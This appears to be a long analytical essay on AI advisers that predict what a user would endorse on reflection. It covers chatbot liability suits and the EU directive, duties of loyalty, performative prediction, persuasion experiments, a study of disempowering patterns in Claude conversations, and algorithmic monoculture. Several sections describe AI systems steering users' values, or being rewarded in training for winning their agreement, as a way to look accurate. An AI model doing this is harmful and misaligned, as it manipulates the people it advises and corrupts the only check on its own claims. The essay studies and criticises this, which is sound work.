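It isn't settled whether American product liability law covers chatbots. Under strict liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. But *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have usually regarded software as a service. In a motion filed in May 2026, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for such claims, according to a summary in Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

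In the most important ruling so far, however, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss a lawsuit against Google and Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who killed himself after becoming dependent on the chatbot, had brought the case. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that the strict liability claim about the chatbot's design survived. But the judge treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested the claim.

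Claimants must also prove causation. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to loved ones and crisis services more than a hundred times, as quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

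On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they accuse it of breaking consumer protection law by making misleading claims about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage people to trust it. The states have not yet proved these allegations. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Such an order would provide a remedy that no single user could obtain by complaining to the chatbot.

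### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) removes one of the American uncertainties by imposing liability without fault for defective products and expressly including software. Its thirteenth recital says that the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

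The directive also makes companies answerable, in a sense. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. The court can also presume a defect or its effects if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. Maya could get more from a company this way than by asking its AI adviser to explain its advice.

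But she could claim only for a type of damage that the directive recognises. The European Parliament's summary lists death, personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, and damage to property. The directive itself also covers the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Another recital says that purely economic loss should not by itself trigger liability.

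The thirteenth recital also says that information is not a product, which is a further obstacle. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The company behind an AI adviser could argue that its verdicts are also just information. Maya could reply that the software's purpose is to give verdicts, so it is defective if it gives bad ones. Courts are unlikely to settle this quickly, and the American distinction between an app and the ideas expressed in it leaves much the same question open.

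### Steered toward the wrong life

If Maya had followed the AI adviser's verdict instead of Ruth's, and had come to the same conclusion two years later, she would be alive and well and her property would be intact. The salary she gave up would be an economic loss. Clinical depression would count under the directive, but the court would be compensating her for the depression and not for having lived a life she would not have endorsed, which the directive does not list as damage.

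The American suits follow the same pattern, even when they allege that a chatbot influenced someone's values. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias's parents allege that over three months ChatGPT led their son from Marcus Aurelius and Stoicism towards nihilism, but their claim is for wrongful death. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor who alleges ChatGPT mixed spiritual guidance with bad medical advice is suing over the pulmonary embolism he suffered after delaying care.

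Courts can sometimes recognise that someone has lost the life they wanted to live. In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital* (2003), a woman with a severe visual impairment had asked to be sterilised because she didn't want children. The operation failed and she had a healthy son. The House of Lords refused her the cost of raising him, but awarded £15,000 because the hospital's negligence had denied her the chance to live as she had wished and planned. But she had told the doctors what she wanted, and the operation had clearly failed. Maya would have to prove what she would have endorsed, which is what she had asked the adviser to tell her.

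A consumer protection claim might suit her better. If the company advertised that its adviser predicted people's considered values as well as a close friend could, and had never tested this, she could complain that the advertisement misled her. She might get her subscription fees back.

Maya couldn't sue Ruth for bad advice either, and nobody thinks this makes Ruth untrustworthy. The law matters more for the AI adviser because little of the informal accountability between friends applies to it.

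### Professional duties and loyal AI

People trust doctors and lawyers they hardly know, partly because the law requires these professionals to be loyal to them. Professional bodies also decide who may practise, and can end the career of someone who abuses the position. These duties can be enforced even when nobody knows what the best advice would have been. A client who loses in court may never learn whether another lawyer would have won, but a regulator can still punish her lawyer for secretly working for the other side.

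That is promising for Maya's question, which has no known correct answer to check a verdict against. A regulator could require the company to disclose who pays it, record which version gave each verdict, and tell users about faults it discovers. The regulator could enforce these rules without knowing what Maya would endorse. Lerner and Tetlock found that people reason more carefully when they must justify their methods than when they answer only for results, which also favours such rules.

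Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* that Wan's parents allege ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Maya, however, is asking what she would think of a job, which no profession covers and nobody needs a licence to answer.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that some companies owe duties of loyalty because of what they know about us. He called these companies "information fiduciaries". Like a lawyer's clients, users of online companies reveal a great deal, depend on the company and can't easily see what it does. Balkin thought these companies should owe lighter duties than a doctor does. They could still make money from personal data, but they couldn't invite people's trust and then use the data to manipulate or harm them.

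Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by holding people's attention and selling advertising, its shareholders' interests conflict with those of its users, and a vague duty to users would probably give way to the shareholders' interests. They also worried that the proposal would draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting the advertising business. Balkin replied that a company's duty to shareholders doesn't permit it to break the law, so legislators could put users first. This seems legally right, but Khan and Pozen doubt that anyone would enforce the duty against a company whose whole business depends on ignoring it. That doubt is weaker for an adviser that Maya pays for than for one funded by advertising,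 though the company still wants her to renew.

Later proposals are more specific. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021) proposed forbidding companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to AI assistants under the name "AI loyalty". They argued that developers should build assistants to serve their users from the start and disclose any conflicts of interest that remain.

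A duty of loyalty would stop the company from taking a relocation firm's money to tip Maya's verdict towards "go". But it wouldn't settle what an honest company should aim for. Her best interests, her wishes this evening and what she would endorse on reflection could all conflict, and an adviser could claim to be loyal to any of them. The proposals could make the company about as honest as Ruth, but they do little to make its adviser's judgment as accurate as hers.

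### Leaving a person responsible

Earp and colleagues, who designed the P4, want hospital policies to keep the patient's relatives and medical team responsible for treatment decisions. The P4's prediction would be one more piece of evidence, and families could decline to use it unless the patient was known to have wanted it. Having to explain why they disagreed with the prediction might show whether relatives were following the patient's wishes or their own.

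Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, doubt that families would feel so free. They describe Ms. P, a patient in intensive care whose children must decide about dialysis. Suppose the children think dialysis won't help her, but the P4 predicts she would want it. The children may know about a recent decline that her old Facebook posts don't reflect, and still find it hard to go against what looks like a direct answer. Doctors may also feel bound by the prediction. Courts give priority to what the patient would have chosen over what others think is best for her, so the more accurate the P4 seems, the more its prediction looks like the decision the law requires.

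Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that counselling could explain how much weight the output deserves. They concede that even an optional tool might put pressure on people to use it, as one of their reviewers argued. They recommend small, controlled trials to measure this pressure before the P4 is widely used. Until someone runs those trials, the rule may leave relatives to answer for decisions they felt unable to make differently. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because a person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

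Maya's case is worse in one respect. Ms. P's doctors and her children can question each other before anyone acts on the prediction. If a company copies the rule by telling Maya that the decision is hers, responsibility stays with Maya, who asked because she had stopped trusting her own judgment. She could regain some of Ms. P's safeguard by asking Ruth or her aunt to go through the verdict with her before she acts and say what they think is wrong with it.

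## Influence on the person advised

Discussing a verdict with her aunt helps Maya only if her aunt can still change Maya's mind. If the verdict came from Ruth, her aunt probably can, because Ruth's influence is limited. Ruth sees Maya most Thursdays, argues about as well as most people, and gets tired of a subject. Maya may also have heard her aunt say the opposite by the weekend.

These limits reduce the harm when Ruth is wrong and make Maya's later opinion a fairer test of Ruth's prediction. If Ruth says in March that Maya would endorse staying, and Maya does endorse it in June, Ruth probably saw something true about her, because a remark over dinner is unlikely to have produced that opinion by itself.

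An AI adviser has none of these limits unless someone builds them in. Maya can consult it at three in the morning, when her friends are asleep, and it produces several hundred fluent words in seconds. She also uses it for her budget, her colleagues and her father's appointments, so it may influence how she describes her life long before she asks about the post abroad. Perhaps it once labelled her visits to her father "caregiving load" while helping with her calendar, and she now uses the phrase herself. If she later agrees with its advice about the post, that could be because its model of her was accurate or because it persuaded her.

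### Learning and steering

A performative prediction changes the thing it predicts, and so can make itself true. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

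Machine learning usually treats the people it makes predictions about as fixed. A developer has a collection of cases, which follow some distribution D, and looks for the model settings θ that give the smallest average error on them. Perdomo and colleagues replaced D with D(θ), the distribution of cases that results once people are using the model with settings θ. They called the average error on those cases the performative risk:

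PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on case Z. The settings θ appear twice because they determine both what the model predicts and, through those predictions, what people then do.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split this quantity into two parts. Let φ be the model in use before the new one, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average penalty for model θ on cases that follow distribution D. Then:

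PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on people as they are now. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this error "learning". The part in brackets is the change in error that comes from people responding to the new model, and when it is negative, steering people has lowered the model's error.

Suppose an adviser predicts what each of 100 people would endorse on reflection, keeps the predictions sealed, and is right about 70 of them. If it had instead told each person its prediction, and this had persuaded one in five of the 30 it got wrong, it would have been right about six more people and scored 76%. In the equation, the error from the first term is 30 points and steering subtracts six. The adviser would know nothing more about anyone, since the six extra successes would all be people it had misjudged.

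More generally, an adviser that is right about a share a of people, and wins over a share s of the rest, scores a + s(1 − a). A coin toss is right half the time. If it could win over half the people it was wrong about, it would score 75% and beat an adviser that was right about 70% and persuaded nobody. (This assumes that nobody reacts against a correct verdict. If one in ten of the original 70 did, the 76% would fall to 69%.)

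A company can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from steering, but it could find out by telling a random half of its volunteers the verdict and keeping it sealed for the rest. In the example, the sealed group would score 70% and the group told the verdict would score 76%. The difference would measure the effect of hearing the verdict, but not the effect of the three years of earlier conversations, which both groups would have had.

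### Sharadin's argument

In *Predicting and Preferring*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin warns that a tool that predicts which treatment a patient would want could also change what the patient wants. A developer can make a prediction more accurate by changing the prediction or by changing the world to fit it. In his view, training by deep learning rewards accuracy however the model achieves it, so nothing in the training deters a model from shaping the preferences it predicts. People tend to like things more after seeing them more often, and telling someone that she prefers something may make her prefer it.

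He shows why this would be wrong with an imaginary consultation. A doctor tells a patient that the hospital's model has predicted she would prefer radiation to surgery, and that he will book the radiation, since both would work equally well. She says she prefers surgery. The doctor checks his notes and offers to show her statistics on deaths during surgery and gruesome pictures of operations that went wrong. She declines, he complains that she is lowering the model's accuracy score, and she asks for a referral.

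Doctors can sometimes be justified in trying to change a patient's preferences for the sake of her health, for instance by persuading someone with a religious objection to accept a blood transfusion she needs. Improving a model's accuracy can't justify it. Sharadin accepts that any model in use will probably shape some preferences as a side effect, but he objects to a model shaping them as a means to accuracy. He thinks ethics boards should block trials with patients until researchers can show that a model has no incentive to do this, and he knows of no method for showing it.

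This argument applies poorly to the incapacitated patients these tools are for, because they mostly can't hear the predictions and so can't be swayed by them. It applies better to someone who uses such a tool to draft instructions while she is well, and better still to Maya, who will hear the verdict and then think about it for two weeks.

The premise about training also needs more care. Sharadin follows other researchers in saying that a model has an incentive to do something if and only if doing it increases the model's performance or reward. Whether shaping people increases either one depends on where the training data come from.

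Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 questionnaires that people completed last year. The developer's software compares the model's predictions with the recorded answers and adjusts the model's settings to reduce the error. The predictions can't change what people wrote, so the distribution doesn't depend on θ, the part of the equation in brackets is zero, and training can't favour settings that steer people. The finished model may still influence people who hear its predictions, but only as a side effect, which Sharadin allows. He could correctly reply that training on fixed data doesn't deter shaping either, but failing to deter it is less worrying than rewarding it.

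Retraining is a more difficult case, which an example from Perdomo and colleagues helps explain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of people with records like Maya's would endorse going if nobody advised them. Hearing a forecast adds to that 70% a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, so a forecast of 70% produces a result of 74%. The developer retrains the model on the new data, it forecasts 74%, and the result is 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the result both settle at 75%.

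Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. Training never rewarded the model for steering people, since each round only fitted it to people as the developer found them at the time. Yet the final forecast is five points higher than it would be if people had never heard a forecast, and nothing in the data indicates a problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

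A developer who compared the results of deploying different models could get a still better score. Under the scoring rule in this example, which penalises the square of the error, the best forecast is about 83%, although only about 77% of people would then endorse going. The exaggeration improves the score because it makes people more alike, and so easier to predict. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field aims to find algorithms that produce models which work well on the distribution those models create. That aim is sensible for traffic forecasts, but Maya has reason to fear a model that pursues it with people's values.

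Training on user feedback can directly reward steering users. If a company asks users whether a verdict was right and trains the adviser to get more of them to say yes, the training rewards persuading a user as much as understanding her. The incentive is weaker, but still present, if the company trains several models on fixed data, tests them on users, and keeps the one they agree with most. Sharadin's premise is therefore too broad as a claim about all deep learning, but it fits some likely ways of building Maya's adviser.

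### When agreement is the only check

The AI's verdict on what Maya would endorse on reflection can influence the only check on it, which is whether she later agrees. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because a forecast can't change the weather and anyone can see whether it rained. Researchers who study treatment preferences can at least record a patient's answer before she hears the prediction, but nobody has a record of what Maya would endorse on reflection.

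Maya is torn enough that either verdict might come true. If the adviser told her she would endorse going, she might spend the two weeks noticing how well her father manages and conclude that the adviser was right. If it told her she would endorse staying, she might remember his two falls and agree with that instead. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some public forecast can always come true even though it influences the outcome, provided that the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast. But this doesn't rule out several forecasts that would each come true. If "go" and "stay" would both be accurate, accuracy gives the adviser no reason to prefer either, and some accident of its training may determine which one it gives.

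The definition of reflective endorsement doesn't exclude this, since Maya could meet all its conditions after hearing either verdict. One could repair the definition by asking what she would endorse if she had not heard the verdict. The adviser could then be wrong even if she came to agree with it. This works for a single verdict but is harder to apply to three years of daily conversation. There is no version of Maya who lived those years without the adviser, and using her values from three years ago would ignore everything she has learned since.

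Maya might not recognise a false picture of herself, even if she thinks she would, because people tend to find vague descriptions of themselves accurate. This is known as the Forer effect. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, and a week later he handed each of them a supposedly individual profile. They all received the same text, which he had taken largely from an astrology book. It included claims that they tended to be self-critical and sometimes doubted whether they had made the right decision. On average the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

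An adviser could tell Maya that she values achievement but is devoted to the people she loves, and would regret a choice that betrayed either. She would probably feel understood, but the same description would fit almost anyone with a job and a parent. If the adviser then immediately recommends a choice, she may trust the recommendation because the description seemed right.

Maya could test the portrait by having someone remove the identifying details, mix it with portraits the adviser wrote for four other users, and ask her to pick out her own. One correct pick could be luck, so the company would need to try this with many users. If they pick their own no more than one time in five, the portraits contain little that is specific to each person. A portrait that fits only Maya still wouldn't show that the verdict is right, because two advisers could agree about what she is like and disagree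 about what she would endorse.

### Experiments on moral advice

The first experiments on chatbots and moral advice used a dilemma in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. In late 2022, ChatGPT sometimes advised sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an experiment in which each participant read one of these answers. Of those who read advice in favour, 63% thought pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it.

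Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, report a follow-up with 1,269 people from May 2023. After opposite advice, the figures were 70% and 27% when people knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, and 75% and 18% when the researchers attributed it to a moral adviser. Everyone received advice, so the 43-point gap for ChatGPT combines the effects of advice in both directions and overstates the effect of a single piece of advice. The result is also limited because few people have settled views about pushing a stranger off a bridge. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies of 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's, though some decisions, including those based on negative emotions, were resistant to it.

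Distrusting an AI adviser may do little to stop its advice from influencing Maya. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett gave people advice on everyday moral dilemmas from humans and from language models. Participants rated the human advisers as more trustworthy, but found the models' advice just as persuasive.

Another experiment tested whether the influence lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For half the scenarios, a chatbot then argued for leniency if the person had been strict and for strictness if they had been lenient. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When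 it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed for scenarios that people discussed with a neutral chatbot.

The sample is small, and the design makes the result hard to interpret. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has spoken to them. Because each person's first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed, this drift would look like persuasion. The neutral condition doesn't obviously rule this out, because its average combines people whose first ratings were high with people whose first ratings were low, and their drifts could cancel. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses exclude this explanation. A simpler design would have assigned the direction at random.

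### Persuasion by experts and by AI

The largest study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

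The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did, 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved people 4.1 points further. No human persuader in these experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional fundraiser.

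The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as much as accurate ones. People could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

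These results make it plausible that a verdict wins over one in five people, as assumed earlier. Of the people who opposed a position beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But the AI was told to persuade, as Maya's adviser presumably isn't, and people's feelings about a parent may be harder to change than their views on policy. The human persuaders were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's advantage may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts, so the study doesn't show that an AI would be more persuasive than Ruth.

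Most of the effect had also faded five to ten months later. Among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect of verdicts about a person's values faded at the same rate, only about one of the six people in the earlier example would still agree by then, and the adviser's score would fall from 76% to about 71%. A company that wants to measure an adviser's knowledge rather than its influence should therefore wait before asking users whether a verdict was right. Waiting doesn't help Maya, who has to answer the firm in two weeks. She also talks to her adviser most days, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or increase it.

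Maya may not learn from experience how far to trust the adviser, because nobody will show her the correct answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this, using questions about science, logic and probability. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the one that was always right. These were puzzles, not questions about anyone's values, but Maya is in the same position as the people who didn't see the answers.

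### Real conversations with Claude

The experiments show what AI can do when researchers tell it to persuade. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use. They ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values.

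Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, and severe cases involving value judgments were rarer still. But moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the cases involving value judgments, users nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong, and seldom disputed the answer.

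Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. In 0.018% of conversations, they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted sending it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments, but their method could detect one only if the user noticed it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had gradually changed would have no reason to complain. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the classifiers were Anthropic models, though the researchers checked them against human ratings.

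In the study's separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that trained an AI directly on these ratings could encourage this kind of influence.

Companies often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward when training the first. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the second model scored highest. Choosing answers by these scores didn't reduce the share that took over the user's judgment, but didn't increase it much either. This is close to what Sharadin suspected, since the scores didn't discourage such answers, but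 it gives little support to the stronger claim that training rewards them.

### Acceptable shaping

A defender of the AI adviser can reply that friends shape each other too. Cocking and Kennett hold that being open to a friend's direction is part of close friendship, and Maya would be a different person without Ruth. If influencing Maya's values disqualified an adviser, Ruth would be disqualified too. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all influence, so the critic has to explain which kinds are acceptable.

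Sharadin would answer that nobody should shape a person's preferences as a means to accurate predictions. Ruth doesn't try to change Maya's mind just to prove herself right, or at least Maya would think less of her if she did. This principle explains what is wrong with an adviser that a company has trained to win agreement. But it permits an adviser that changes Maya just as much by accident, even though she would lose as much.

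Sharma and colleagues judge influence by its result instead. They consider it harmful to the extent that it leaves someone with inaccurate beliefs, value judgments untrue to her values, or actions that don't fit them. This standard allows a great deal of influence, including some kinds of deference. It is the right standard, though Maya can apply only part of it. She can check whether the adviser misled her about her father's health, but to judge whether it distorted her values, she would need to know what they were without its influence.

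A third approach is to ask how the change came about. In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process. Maya can remember many of the conversations in which Ruth changed her mind, and she is glad of most of them. She might feel differently if she learned that she had picked up a way of describing her father from software a company had tuned to win her approval.

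This approach is the most useful of the three because Maya can sometimes find out how she was influenced even when she can't tell whether the result is right. Its weakness is that an adviser could also change which kinds of influence she would resist. She would do better to decide which kinds to resist before she starts using the AI. For example, she might welcome new facts and objections she hadn't considered, but not the same conclusion repeated every evening in new words.

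Other measures can partly replace the limits on Ruth's influence. Maya could write down her own answer and her reasons before she sees the verdict, so she can tell afterwards what changed. The company could keep users' agreement out of the training, and publish how the adviser's accuracy differs between people who hear its verdicts and people who don't. It could also limit the adviser to short, slow replies, although in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment an AI limited this way was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

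These measures do little about the influence the adviser has already had. Maya could look for that influence by asking Ruth whether the way Maya talks about her father has changed. Ruth listened to her talk about him for seventeen years before the adviser existed.

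## One adviser for millions of people

Ruth advises perhaps five people. If she is wrong about how daughters come to feel after leaving a frail parent, those five hear the mistake, and most of them know somebody who disagrees with her. An AI adviser with the same misconception may pass it on to everyone who asks. This kind of mistake, which reaches many people at once because they share one adviser, is called a correlated error. It can do harm even if the AI's advice is, on average, as good as a friend's.

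ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). When Anthropic sampled conversations with Claude from about 639,000 users, roughly 38,000, or 6%, asked what the person should do in their own life. About a quarter of these concerned careers, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* If one ChatGPT user in a hundred asked for life advice in a given week, that would be more than 12 million people.

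### A million friends and one model

Suppose a million people are each deciding whether to leave a frail parent, and each asks a different friend. Each friend has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Close to 300,000 people will then get a wrong answer, and the total will rarely differ from 300,000 by more than 1,000. The same is true of other questions, such as whether to forgive a brother.

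Now suppose all million people ask one model, which is wrong for everyone on 20% of question types and right for everyone on the rest. That averages 200,000 wrong answers per question type, so each person is more likely to get good advice from the model than from a friend.

The model is preferable if each mistake harms only the person who makes it, because then only the average number of mistakes matters. The friends can be preferable if mistakes do more harm together than they would separately. If a million people wrongly left their parents in the same year, home-care services could not expand fast enough, but they might cope with 300,000. In this example, the friends do better overall if a million simultaneous mistakes cause more than one and a half times the harm of a million separate ones.

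People can also learn from each other's choices. Maya could meet women whose own friends gave them different advice and see how they got on, but if they all asked one model, she might meet only women who had heard what she heard. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* draws on Friedrich Hayek to argue more broadly that if too many people follow a single decision rule, society becomes fragile and loses the experiments from which it learns.

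The example is too simple for an adviser that models each person separately, because it wouldn't give everyone the same verdict. Such an adviser could still be biased in the same direction for all of them. Suppose that, on reflection, half of the million would endorse going and half would endorse staying. The friends mislead 150,000 people in each direction, so 500,000 are still told to go. The adviser misleads only 200,000, but it wrongly tells 150,000 people to go and only 50,000 to stay. That brings the number told to go to 600,000, so 100,000 more people may leave even though fewer get a wrong answer.

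### Monoculture in hiring

Research on this problem began with employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

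If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires the top candidate on its list and the second hires the next one. If the second firm had made its own ranking, it might have spotted a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for the loss of independent rankings. Both firms then use it and do worse than if neither had.

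Later work suggests that the danger depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that in one model of hiring, monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof also depends on firms competing for the same people. Maya doesn't compete with anyone to find out what she would endorse, but she would have to compete if an adviser sent thousands of people after the same few posts abroad.

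Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the applicants rather than the firms. They use the term "outcome homogenization" for the same people getting a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people who get a bad result everywhere by the share expected if the results were independent. If two employers each reject 30% of applicants independently, 9% of applicants will be rejected by both. If the employers use identical software, 30% will be rejected by both, and the measure rises from 1 to about 3.3.

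Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to fail the same people. Systems that shared training data reliably did. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks), because much depended on how developers adapted it.

If Maya distrusts one AI adviser, she can ask another company's. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time. Both will be wrong in only 4% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% if their errors are the same. The second opinion helps her little unless the two models make different mistakes.

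### How alike different models are

Different AI models often make the same mistakes on factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

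Asking more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

Value judgments are harder to compare because there is no agreed answer. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and to models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These three models agreed with each other on the verdict about 91% of the time, only slightly more often than the humans did (88%). But when the models and humans picked the moral principles that explained why an act was wrong, the models' choices overlapped much more than the humans' did (0.69 against 0.42,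 where 1 means identical choices).

The models also cited promise-keeping much less than the humans did in cases about duties and excuses. If Maya had promised her mother to look after her father, several advisers might all give that promise too little weight. The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background. A more varied group might have agreed less than 88% of the time, which would make the models look more alike by comparison.

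*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found a similarly narrow range of values in models' explanations. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the humans' top ten. The models also matched human judgments least well where people disagreed, and Maya's dilemma is probably one of those cases.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Maya's dilemma. It tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, which won less often than any other kind of value. If Maya's adviser leans the same way, it will tend to tell people in her position to go. The study can't show that this advice would be wrong, because it didn't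 measure what the people asking would have endorsed. It also forced the models to choose between two options and assumed that one value lay behind each.

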